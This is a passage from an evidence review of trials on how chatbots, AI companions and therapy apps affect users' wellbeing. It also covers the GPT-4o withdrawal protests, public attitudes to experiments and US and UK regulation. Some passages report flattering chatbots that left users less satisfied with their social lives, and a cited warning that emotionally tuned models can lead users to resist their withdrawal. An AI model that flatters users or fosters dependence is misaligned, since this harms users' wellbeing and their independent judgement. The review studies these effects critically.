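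Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, by 0.09 on a combined wellbeing score. At two to three weeks, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), and both groups were roughly back where they had started. The trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, but any lasting advantage of discussing a problem over discussing a hobby was tiny.

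The trial also shows how easily a company could misread its own data. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice gained more in wellbeing than those who ignored it, but people who followed advice about their hobbies gained at least as much. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Likewise, 6% to 8% of participants crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same in every group, but it would have looked alarming without that comparison.

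Kirk and colleagues also assigned topics at random and found something similar over a longer period. After four weeks, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11), and relied on the model more. The comparison can't show whether going over one's troubles every day is slightly harmful or debating policy with a chatbot is slightly beneficial.

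In both trials, the researchers told people what to talk about. Someone who opens ChatGPT after an argument with their husband has a more pressing need than a participant who has to pick a topic from a menu. A conversation that has no effect on the participant might help or harm the person with the pressing need. People in acute distress would be hard to study this way, since it would be unethical to assign half of them to talk about an unrelated topic such as gardening.

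### Is a chatbot better than no chatbot?

People often cite a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on this question, but it can't answer the question because every participant used ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

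On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that either change could have come from holidays or the season. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a paper proposing measures of how AI affects people's lives, makes the same criticism of the design, noting that no group abstained from chatbots.

The differences between the assigned groups were small and hard to interpret. After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people who used a voice were a little less lonely (by less than 0.1 SD) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. But the voices also made people chat longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. If the voice drew in some reluctant users who would barely have typed, then comparing voice and text users who chatted for the same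 amount of time would compare different kinds of people, which randomization was supposed to prevent.

Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could choose any topic. In Kirk's trial, emotional topics increased reliance. The two trials used different comparison topics and measured dependence with different questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but no simple rule about personal conversations fits both.

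The trial's best-known result is that heavy users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Although the study was an experiment, this result is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, and some may have talked more because they were lonely that month. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a paper on what happens when companies change or close AI companions, cites the result as "longitudinal experimental work."

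*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without a chatbot. The researchers asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. But only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group, so a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit or harm larger than the effect of any school program in this report.

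The one difference between the groups was that Replika users felt a stronger need for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but this was gone by the end of the third week. The early difference could mean that the chatbot left people unsatisfied, or that it encouraged them to seek out others. Replika users who saw it as more humanlike were also more likely to say it had improved their relationships, but their social health scores showed no such improvement.

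### Apps built to make people feel better

The results are more favorable for apps designed to improve mental health. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested one called Flourish, whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. They randomized 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD. Their loneliness also fell slightly faster, and they did a little better on belonging, resilience and mindfulness.

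The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings. Several of the benefits were barely significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None of the differences in trend would have passed a strict correction for the number of outcomes measured, although the evidence for a difference in positive feelings at six weeks was stronger (p = 0.002). Students knew whether they had the app, and those who had used its cheerful coach for six weeks may have felt they should report some improvement.

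Two of the authors are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. As a sensible precaution, the authors without a financial interest led recruitment and data collection. The company still has an interest in how the results are analyzed and presented, but the paper also reports the disappointing outcomes.

Loneliness fell in both the Flourish group and the waiting-list group, presumably because students make friends as the term goes on. Without the waiting list, Flourish would have got credit for the whole drop. The same mistake could easily have happened in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where everybody had a chatbot.

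Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and tested themselves, is for people with more serious problems. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. The Mental Elf, which had also covered the English school trials, concluded from the study that such a chatbot can reduce clinical symptoms.

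Dartmouth's publicity piece *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports more impressive figures, with average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These figures measure changes among people who used Therabot, without comparing them with people on the waiting list. Many users would probably have improved anyway, as with the teenagers sent on prison visits. If depressive symptoms had fallen by 20% on the waiting list, for example, Therabot could have caused only about 31 of the 51 percentage points.

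In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, says that nothing replaces in-person care, but that there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider in the United States. His team also warns that such systems can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them. The trial therefore supports a supervised treatment for people who might otherwise get none, but not the use of a general chatbot as therapy just because a company has given it a sympathetic tone.

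Older therapy chatbots, most of which followed scripts, gave similar results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first trial of Woebot, students who used it for two weeks scored about 0.44 SD lower on depression than students who only got information.

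### Why do some trials find benefits and others nothing?

The trials differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. One small trial helps because it compared two kinds of chatbot with no chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned people to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT, or no chatbot for three weeks. They analyzed data from 147 people. On one of two depression scales, both chatbot groups did better than the group with no chatbot, by 0.47 SD for ChatMind and 0.44 SD for ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or the other depression scale.

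| Trial | Compared with | Length | Result | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the same chatbot | 4 weeks | No difference in emotional or social health | Oxford, UK government institute |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral version (main comparison) | 3 weeks | No difference in mood; lower social satisfaction | Oxford, Stanford, UK government institute |
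| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about hobbies | One chat, follow-up at 2 to 3 weeks | No lasting difference in wellbeing | UK government institute, Limbic AI |
| Fang and colleagues | Other voices and topics | 4 weeks | Small, mixed differences | MIT, OpenAI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 3 weeks | No difference detected, but imprecise | Princeton |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | 6 weeks | More positive feelings, slightly less loneliness; no change in depression | Universities and the app's maker |
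| Heinz and colleagues | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Fewer symptoms | Dartmouth, which built the chatbot |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT, and nothing | 3 weeks | Lower depression than nothing on one scale; no difference between chatbots | Palacký University, with help from a sister app |

The results depend largely on the comparison group. In Kuta's trial, ChatGPT users did better than people who got nothing, but there was no clear difference between them and people who got ChatMind. Without the group that got nothing, the researchers would have reported only that a therapy app is no better than ChatGPT, and readers might have concluded that AI therapy doesn't work. Every clear benefit in the table comes from a comparison with no chatbot, and the trials that compared two conversations found little or no difference in general wellbeing.

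The null results therefore don't show that talking to a chatbot does nothing. Perhaps almost any regular, friendly conversation helps a bit, and changing its tone or topic makes no further difference. But people on a waiting list get no attention and know they have been given nothing that might help. Some of the benefit over a waiting list probably comes from these differences rather than from anything the chatbot wrote. To find out how much, a trial would need to give the comparison group a convincing alternative activity. Guingrich and Graziano used word games for this, but far too few people played them.

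Kuta's trial was small as well. With 60 ChatGPT users and 43 people who got nothing, a difference must be almost 0.4 SD to be significant in a simple comparison. The estimate of 0.44 is just above that threshold, so it is probably too high. The margin of error for the comparison between the two chatbots is also about 0.4 SD, so ChatMind could be considerably better or worse than ChatGPT. More people dropped out of the ChatMind group, and only 39% of that group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers recruited partly through a wellbeing app with the same parent company as ChatMind, so they probably attracted people who like such apps.

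How distressed people were at the start also matters. On a common depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, somebody who scores 3 can improve by at most 3 points. Therabot's users had symptoms or were at high risk, but most people in the trials by Kirk and Luettgau came from the general public. The Flourish trial fits this explanation, since its students were not patients and their depression did not change. Kuta's trial fits less well because it excluded people in psychiatric treatment and still found an effect on depression, though it may have attracted many untreated people with symptoms.

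There is little evidence that expert design for therapy is what makes a chatbot help. The favorable trials mostly tested purpose-built products, but they also used waiting lists as the comparison, and Therabot's users had more room to improve. Only Kuta's trial separates the effect of the product from that of the comparison group, and it found no advantage for the purpose-built app. Designers of therapy apps may still have good reasons for their extra work, such as handling crises safely. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a two-week trial with 160 people, compared two versions of Woebot, one with generative AI and one with scripts. Because both groups used Woebot, the trial can isolate what generative AI adds but can't show whether Woebot helps.

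A structured chatbot seems to reduce symptoms in distressed people who would otherwise be waiting for help, at least for a few weeks. Making a general chatbot warmer doesn't seem to improve the average person's mental health. It is still unclear whether using ChatGPT every day makes an ordinary person better off, which is the question that applies to the most people.

The models have also changed. The large trials of general-purpose chatbots used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues collected their data between January and April 2026 but still used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Newer models handle obvious crises much better, so a trial of one might find less harm. But people might also find a newer model better company and grow more attached to it than Kirk's participants did to theirs.

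### What about people who already have AI companions?

Surveys of people who use AI companions by choice often find worse outcomes than the trials do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, at two points in time. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to users who are becoming deeply attached, cites several other studies that link companion use to loneliness, especially in a subgroup whose emotional dependence grows. It also cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

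As with heavy ChatGPT users, loneliness may have drawn people to companions. Following people over time helps somewhat, but it can't rule out that something else, such as losing a job, led them both to withdraw from friends and to rely on the app. The Character.AI researchers also changed how they measured companionship. In the first survey, people picked one main reason for using the app, and in the second they rated several.

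Researchers use quasi-experiments to look for causal effects without random assignment, for example by comparing changes in users of AI companions with changes in similar people. *Disrupted Companionship* describes one by Yuan and colleagues, based on social media posts. Companion users came to express several kinds of distress more often, though in interviews users also described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations. People who post about an AI companion may be unusually devoted to it or unusually troubled, so the result might not apply to people who use one briefly and don't post about it.

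The trials recruited mostly ordinary people, gave them short daily conversations and stopped after a few weeks. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. If companions mainly harm people who spend hours with them over a year, trials like these would miss it. *Optimising for Flourishing* adds that people might not feel lonelier at first, even if they see others less and gradually get worse at making friends.

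The null results from the trials don't refute the warnings from the surveys. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in having an AI companion later. If some of them act on that interest, they will appear in future surveys as people who chose a companion for themselves, even though a chatbot's design influenced that choice.

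## How far does the comparison between school programs and AI models hold?

Researchers have tested only a few chatbot characters on users, and companies have released many more. To guess how the untested ones will turn out, one can look at what happened to similar programs in schools:

1. School mindfulness, D.A.R.E. and programs like them had good intentions, a plausible theory, encouraging early results and satisfied participants.
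2. In large randomized trials, most such programs helped little or not at all, and a few seem to have done harm.
3. The characters and wellbeing behaviors that AI companies build have the same features.
4. So a new character or wellbeing behavior will probably help users little, if at all, and may harm some of them.

The conclusion is a forecast, and its reliability depends on how closely chatbots resemble school lessons. The rule that a company shouldn't claim to have improved users' wellbeing until it has measured the effect doesn't depend on that comparison. Where direct evidence exists, it should outweigh the forecast. For example, Kirk and colleagues tested whether a month with a warm chatbot is healthier than a month with a cold one and found no difference, so there is no need to infer the answer from MYRIAD.

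### What lessons and chatbots share

The comparison holds in several respects. The founders of .b and the people who train Claude mean well and have sensible theories. Both school programs and AI models reach people with very different needs. A class includes struggling and contented pupils, and ChatGPT's users include people who want a recipe and people whose marriage has just ended. Ordinary schoolteachers taught .b after a short training, and chatbots comfort people with no clinician present. The Mindfulness in Schools Project and OpenAI both measured approval, the first by counting pupils who enjoyed the course and the second by counting thumbs-up ratings.

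But a shared feature supports the forecast only if it helps explain why programs disappoint. Serving mixed groups helps explain it, because a benefit for a few people shrinks when averaged over everyone. Relying on satisfaction also helps explain it, because people can be satisfied with a program that doesn't work. Good intentions don't explain it, since successful programs have them too.

School programs often disappoint because they get weaker as less committed teachers take them over. This is less of a problem for chatbots, because a company can give the same model to a hundred million users. The online growth mindset lessons, which worked, had the same advantage.

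A chatbot may also be a stronger intervention than a lesson. It can respond to what a person has just written, and someone may use it every day for years. In Kirk's trial, people who used a warm version of the model saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool than people who used a cold version, by 14 points out of 100. They also believed more strongly that AI is really conscious, by 5 points. Ten .b lessons, by contrast, barely changed pupils' mindfulness. The forecast of little effect is therefore less secure for chatbots, but a stronger intervention can do more harm as well as more good.

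### Pupils have to attend, but users can leave

Adults who dislike ChatGPT can stop using it, unlike pupils in a compulsory .b class. Having a choice might also improve the results. People who seek help from a chatbot are more like the teenagers who signed up for the BESST workshops, which reduced depressive symptoms, than like a whole class.

Few people choose a chatbot for its character. They come for help with an essay or a spreadsheet and get its default character too. In 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying users who missed its warmth. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Free users couldn't choose it, so the figure probably understates how many would have liked to.

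Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even when the user had selected a particular model. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be switched to another model while seeking it.

The freedom to leave also protects people only from harms they notice. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one. Yet when other participants could choose a version, most chose the flattering one.

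### Every model has some character

A school that drops the mindfulness course .b goes back to its usual lessons, but a chatbot company has no equivalent default. A model that answers a grieving user has to do so warmly, coolly or somewhere in between, and refusing to discuss grief is also a way of treating that user.

A cold manner has risks too. At the end of Kirk's trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their model. With the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse after doing so, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% with the other versions.

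A null result therefore has different consequences for a school and a developer. After MYRIAD, a headteacher could drop .b and save the money and teaching time. A developer whose trial finds no difference between a warm character and a cool one still has to pick one. It can reasonably choose the one that people enjoy more or the one that makes fewer mistakes. It has no special reason to presume that the existing character is safe, since that character may never have been tested in a trial either.

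This difference is easy to exaggerate. Pupils who skip .b spend the hour on something else, so MYRIAD also compared two uses of the same class time. A company can leave out a break reminder as easily as a school can leave out a course. A parent deciding whether a 13-year-old should use a chatbot can also choose no chatbot, and comparing two chatbot characters won't help with that decision.

### Can a company take a character back?

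A company can change a model in a day, which should make an untested character less risky than an untested curriculum. But users may object to losing the old model, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning." OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, after adding settings that let users make newer models warmer.

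Lai analyzed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many people also resented having no say. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about users' rights, though the data show only a correlation.

The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who didn't care about the change had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 over eight months, but those also came from people who used the hashtag. Neither study can show how many users were distressed, or for how long.

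The protests also don't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who loved it. Those people may have lost something that helped them. But if a model harmed people by making them dependent, those it harmed most might well oppose its withdrawal most strongly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem.

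A company can withdraw a character most easily just after release, when it knows least about the character's long-term effects. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, users had had it for only a few days. By August, many had used some version of GPT-4o for more than a year.

Rapid replacement limits the damage from a bad AI model, which may be in use for only a few months, whereas the original D.A.R.E. lessons lasted well over a decade. But rapid replacement also makes a year-long follow-up difficult. OpenAI had retired both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by March 11, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-4o lasted longer, but OpenAI changed its behavior while it was in use.

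Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing a trait instead of a particular model. They could give one group warm models and another group cool ones, and keep each group on the same type as new models are released. The result would still be useful after the first models were retired, though it would be less precise about any single model because one company's "warm" may involve more flattery than another's.

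### Some behaviors have another purpose

Some behaviors are worth having even if they don't improve the user's wellbeing, just as schools teach history without claiming that it prevents depression. A model should point out a flaw in a business plan because the user asked for its opinion. It should refuse to help a user poison a neighbor because the neighbor would be harmed. If a large trial found that honest models made people no happier than flattering ones, that would give developers no reason to train models to flatter.

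Evidence of harm would still matter. If blunt corrections made depressed users feel worse, for example, a developer should look for a kinder way to correct them.

A company could abuse this defense by claiming a new purpose for a behavior whenever trial results are disappointing. D.A.R.E.'s supporters did something like this when they praised the friendships between police and pupils after the lessons had failed to reduce drug use. Companies could help prevent this by writing down what each behavior is for before testing it. For example, a break reminder is meant to benefit the user, so after a precise null result the company would have little reason to keep interrupting people.

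### The case for releasing first

The best argument for releasing a wellbeing behavior before testing it is that people already bring their distress to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 British adults in their trial and found that a third had used AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous twelve months, and 4% did so daily. Of that third, 68% used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used one designed for companionship.

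Schools could have continued ordinary lessons while they waited for the results of the MYRIAD trial, but a chatbot has to respond to suicidal users in some way in the meantime. Suppose a company is 70% confident that a new way of responding to these users is better than its current one. If it waits a year for a trial, every suicidal user that year gets the response the company thinks is probably worse. The delay may harm some people, even if nobody can identify them afterward.

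This argument is convincing when the problem is urgent and the current response is poor. It is much weaker for a change of style, since GPT-5.2's lack of chattiness put nobody in danger. It also relies on the company's judgment, and people tend to overestimate what interventions achieve. The forecasters who guessed that government nudges would move behavior by 4 percentage points overestimated the effect by a factor of nearly three.

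An untested default character also has risks. A counselor with a bad habit can harm a few dozen clients, but a default character with the same habit reaches every user. If it left 1 user in 1,000 seriously worse off, a product with a billion users would harm a million people. Their doctors might notice nothing unusual, because each case would look like a private misfortune. Once every user has the new character, the company has no comparison group to help it detect the problem.

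A company can release a change quickly and still learn from it. Companies often release updates in stages, and if they choose at random who gets an update first, they can measure at least the short-term effects by comparing those users with the ones still waiting.

*Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch a large-scale program with uncertain effects than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it. One reason was that politicians wanted to show they could act. An AI company may feel similar pressure to announce a fix for everyone, but it can release the fix gradually without needing a new law or a change to school timetables.

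### Randomizing is cheap, but follow-up costs money

A Facebook study shows how easily an internet company can run a large experiment. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe how Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. It hid some of their friends' cheerful posts from one group and some of the gloomy posts from another. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. When Facebook hid cheerful posts, people used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

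Facebook's experiment found an effect of 0.02 SD, too small for MYRIAD to have distinguished from zero. Facebook had about 155,000 people in each group, so a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.007 SD, against roughly 0.05 SD in MYRIAD. MYRIAD's researchers had to recruit 85 schools and train teachers, while Facebook assigned people to groups by account number.

But counting cheerful words is a poor way to measure happiness, and a week is a short time. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* names time horizon as a major difference between technology companies' tests and medical trials, which often need much longer follow-up. To find out whether an AI model's character makes people lonelier, a company has to ask them, probably more than once, and many won't reply.

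That costs money, but a company of OpenAI's size could afford it. If 10,000 people in each group answered a loneliness questionnaire, the margin of error would be about 0.03 SD, still narrower than MYRIAD's. Schools and charities could plausibly say that they couldn't afford a large trial, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would struggle to say the same.

### Do people object to experiments?

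Companies may also have reason to avoid testing because people can get angry when they learn about it. The education company Pearson randomly gave schools different versions of its teaching software, some with encouraging messages and one without, and the test drew public criticism. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) point out in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that nobody seems to have complained when the software gave no encouragement to anyone. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so without the test Pearson might have given everyone a worse version.

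Meyer and colleagues investigated this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, participants considered a scenario in which a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety steps that prevent infections. They rated how appropriate each option was on a scale from 1 to 5. Printing the steps on doctors' badges averaged 3.93 and putting them on posters averaged 4.35, but an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other averaged 2.74.

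In the four experiments where the researchers analyzed participants' explanations of their ratings, 18% of people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy for everyone made that complaint, although neither description mentioned consent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that randomly serves one or the other, even if none of them minds experiments. One of Meyer's scenarios, about improving teachers' wellbeing, fits this explanation. In it, 12.1% of people objected to one policy, 27.8% to the other and 31.7% to the experiment. If nobody objected to both policies, 39.9% objected to at least one, which is more than objected to the experiment.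 When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios, people rated the experiment about as acceptable as the policy they liked less (3.48 against 3.44).

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked the same people to rate both the policies and the experiment, and still found an aversion to the experiment. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, another team repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but did not find a general aversion when it changed the wording and the questions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team changed too many things at once to tell which mattered. Some people clearly dislike some experiments, but it is uncertain how general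 that dislike is.

People may also choose an experiment that they wouldn't defend on moral grounds. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to get low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% considered an experiment the most moral option. But 72% chose the experiment in another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households. This group could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them an extra reason to want the information. They were also choosing for other people, and might have been warier of an experiment on themselves.

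Avoiding experiments doesn't guarantee a quiet life, either. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone at once, and users were furious.

### What should users know?

Facebook treated its data policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, as consent to the emotion study. The study's journal later published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules for research on people, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

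Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) argues that every change Facebook makes is an A/B test in which one arm never runs, so it seems odd to object only when the company runs both. This is a good reply to someone who objects to randomization itself, but it doesn't excuse Facebook for hiding friends' good news from one group of users, partly to see whether they would write more gloomily.

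Most people would probably object if Facebook did that to everyone, and this seems to matter. In six studies reported in *Critical Condition*, when people accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. A developer comparing two characters it would happily give to everyone is therefore in a much better position than one that makes a chatbot cold to grieving people just to measure the damage.

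The covert experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum is an example of what to avoid. Researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with people on the forum, and stopped after moderators, users and administrators objected. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's comments, lists the complaints: the researchers had not asked for consent, the accounts broke the forum's rules, some claimed professional or trauma-related identities, and they personalized their arguments without permission.

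Public tolerance doesn't settle what a company owes its users, and many users want to know when they are being studied. In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) asked 499 American social media users which features of a study affected how concerned they were about it. More of them rated participants' awareness of the study extremely important (38.3%) than any other feature. Only 11.2% gave that rating to the length of data collection.

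A company could tell users that it compares versions of its chatbot, let them opt out, and ask separately before sending them questions about depression or looking at their medical records. The people who agree may be more trusting or less lonely than the rest, which would limit how widely the results apply. But a long trial is still possible with consent. Kirk's participants all gave informed consent, and 89% of those in the month-long trial completed it.

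## Do laws and health standards ask for proof of benefit?

In the United States, a company generally has to show evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a chatbot as a treatment for depression. A company that says its chatbot helps people cope with stress usually doesn't, even if both chatbots would give a sad user the same answer. A growing number of states require companion chatbots to include certain wellbeing behaviors, such as regularly reminding users that they are talking to a machine, but don't require anyone to show that these behaviors help.

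### A medical claim needs a trial, a wellness claim usually doesn't

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines a digital mental health device as a digital product whose maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The FDA reviews riskier devices before they go on sale. It chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk devices, and it doesn't regulate software that isn't a device. Anthropic hopes people will feel better off after talking to Claude. Because that hope isn't tied to a psychiatric condition, it wouldn't by itself make Claude a medical device under this definition.

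On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its outside advisers how it should judge therapy chatbots built on generative AI. By then it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, a category that includes ChatGPT and Claude.

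FDA rules already require well-controlled clinical trials for non-AI therapy apps that patients use alongside their usual care. The advisers discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They wanted its maker to compare it with something better than a waiting list, test it on people who resemble ordinary patients, and measure both their symptoms and their daily functioning. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot missed signs of danger. Before such a chatbot could be sold without a prescription, they wanted independent researchers to run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

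This advice doesn't bind the FDA, but most existing research falls short of it. Therabot's trial, for example, used a waiting list as its comparison group. Frequent updates are another difficulty. The FDA has a procedure for planning changes to an algorithm in advance, but Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, told the meeting that systems that change constantly are nearly impossible to evaluate.

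Zuckerman also called the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Someone who downloads an app for stress may become severely depressed while still using it. Thomas Hull, a psychologist, disagreed. He presented Ash, a consumer app that supports people with stress and relationship problems, and argued that well-designed wellness products of this kind are low-risk and don't need overly prescriptive new rules.

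The FDA has to limit what it reviews, or it would be reviewing even meditation timers. But under the current limits, a company without a trial can avoid review by promising to calm users rather than cure them. The limits also exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Kirk's trial, most of the people who had sought company or comfort from AI had used these chatbots.

Wellness companies can still get into legal trouble. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that within 14 months, companion apps faced settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million fine in Italy and a complaint involving the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The fine concerned privacy, including age checks, so it doesn't show whether the app benefited its users. A complaint about deceptive practices is more relevant to that question, but it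 is only an accusation.

### Britain's sliding scale

NICE, the institute whose cost thresholds MYRIAD's economists used, also publishes the *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated August 2022). The framework helps people who buy technology for the health service decide how much evidence to ask for. In the original version, the amount depended on the risk to patients.

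For the lowest-risk products, "a plausible mode of action" that people in the field considered useful could be enough, according to Covington's *NICE Adopts Evidence Standards* (2018). Products that diagnose or treat needed at least a high-quality experiment or quasi-experiment comparing patients' outcomes, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Best practice was a high-quality randomized trial in a setting relevant to British care.

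School mindfulness shows how much these levels differ, though it isn't a digital product. The theory behind .b was plausible enough to meet the lowest level. Its non-randomized 2013 pilot was a quasi-experiment, the weakest type of study that NICE would accept for a treatment. MYRIAD was the type that NICE called best practice, and only it could have shown schools that the lessons weren't working.

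NICE's standards, though, are for health service purchasing. Most people choose a chatbot without asking the health service, so the standards don't help a teenager who downloads a companion app at home.

### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. California's law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. This definition probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika.

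The table summarizes the main duties in California's *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) and in two sections of New York's law, *Notifications* and *Prohibitions and requirements* (both New York State Senate, 2025). The information on New York's penalty comes from the business group EACCNY.

| | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders | Tell all users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours of continued use | Tell known minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours of continued use |
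| Other notices | | Tell any user that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled; tell known minors in any case |
| Crisis referral | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis service |
| Penalties | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

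None of these provisions requires a company to show that a reminder or referral helps anyone. California's law uses the term "evidence-based" once, to describe the methods companies use to measure suicidal thoughts. A company can therefore be sued if a reminder fails to appear, but it still complies with the law if its reminders upset people.

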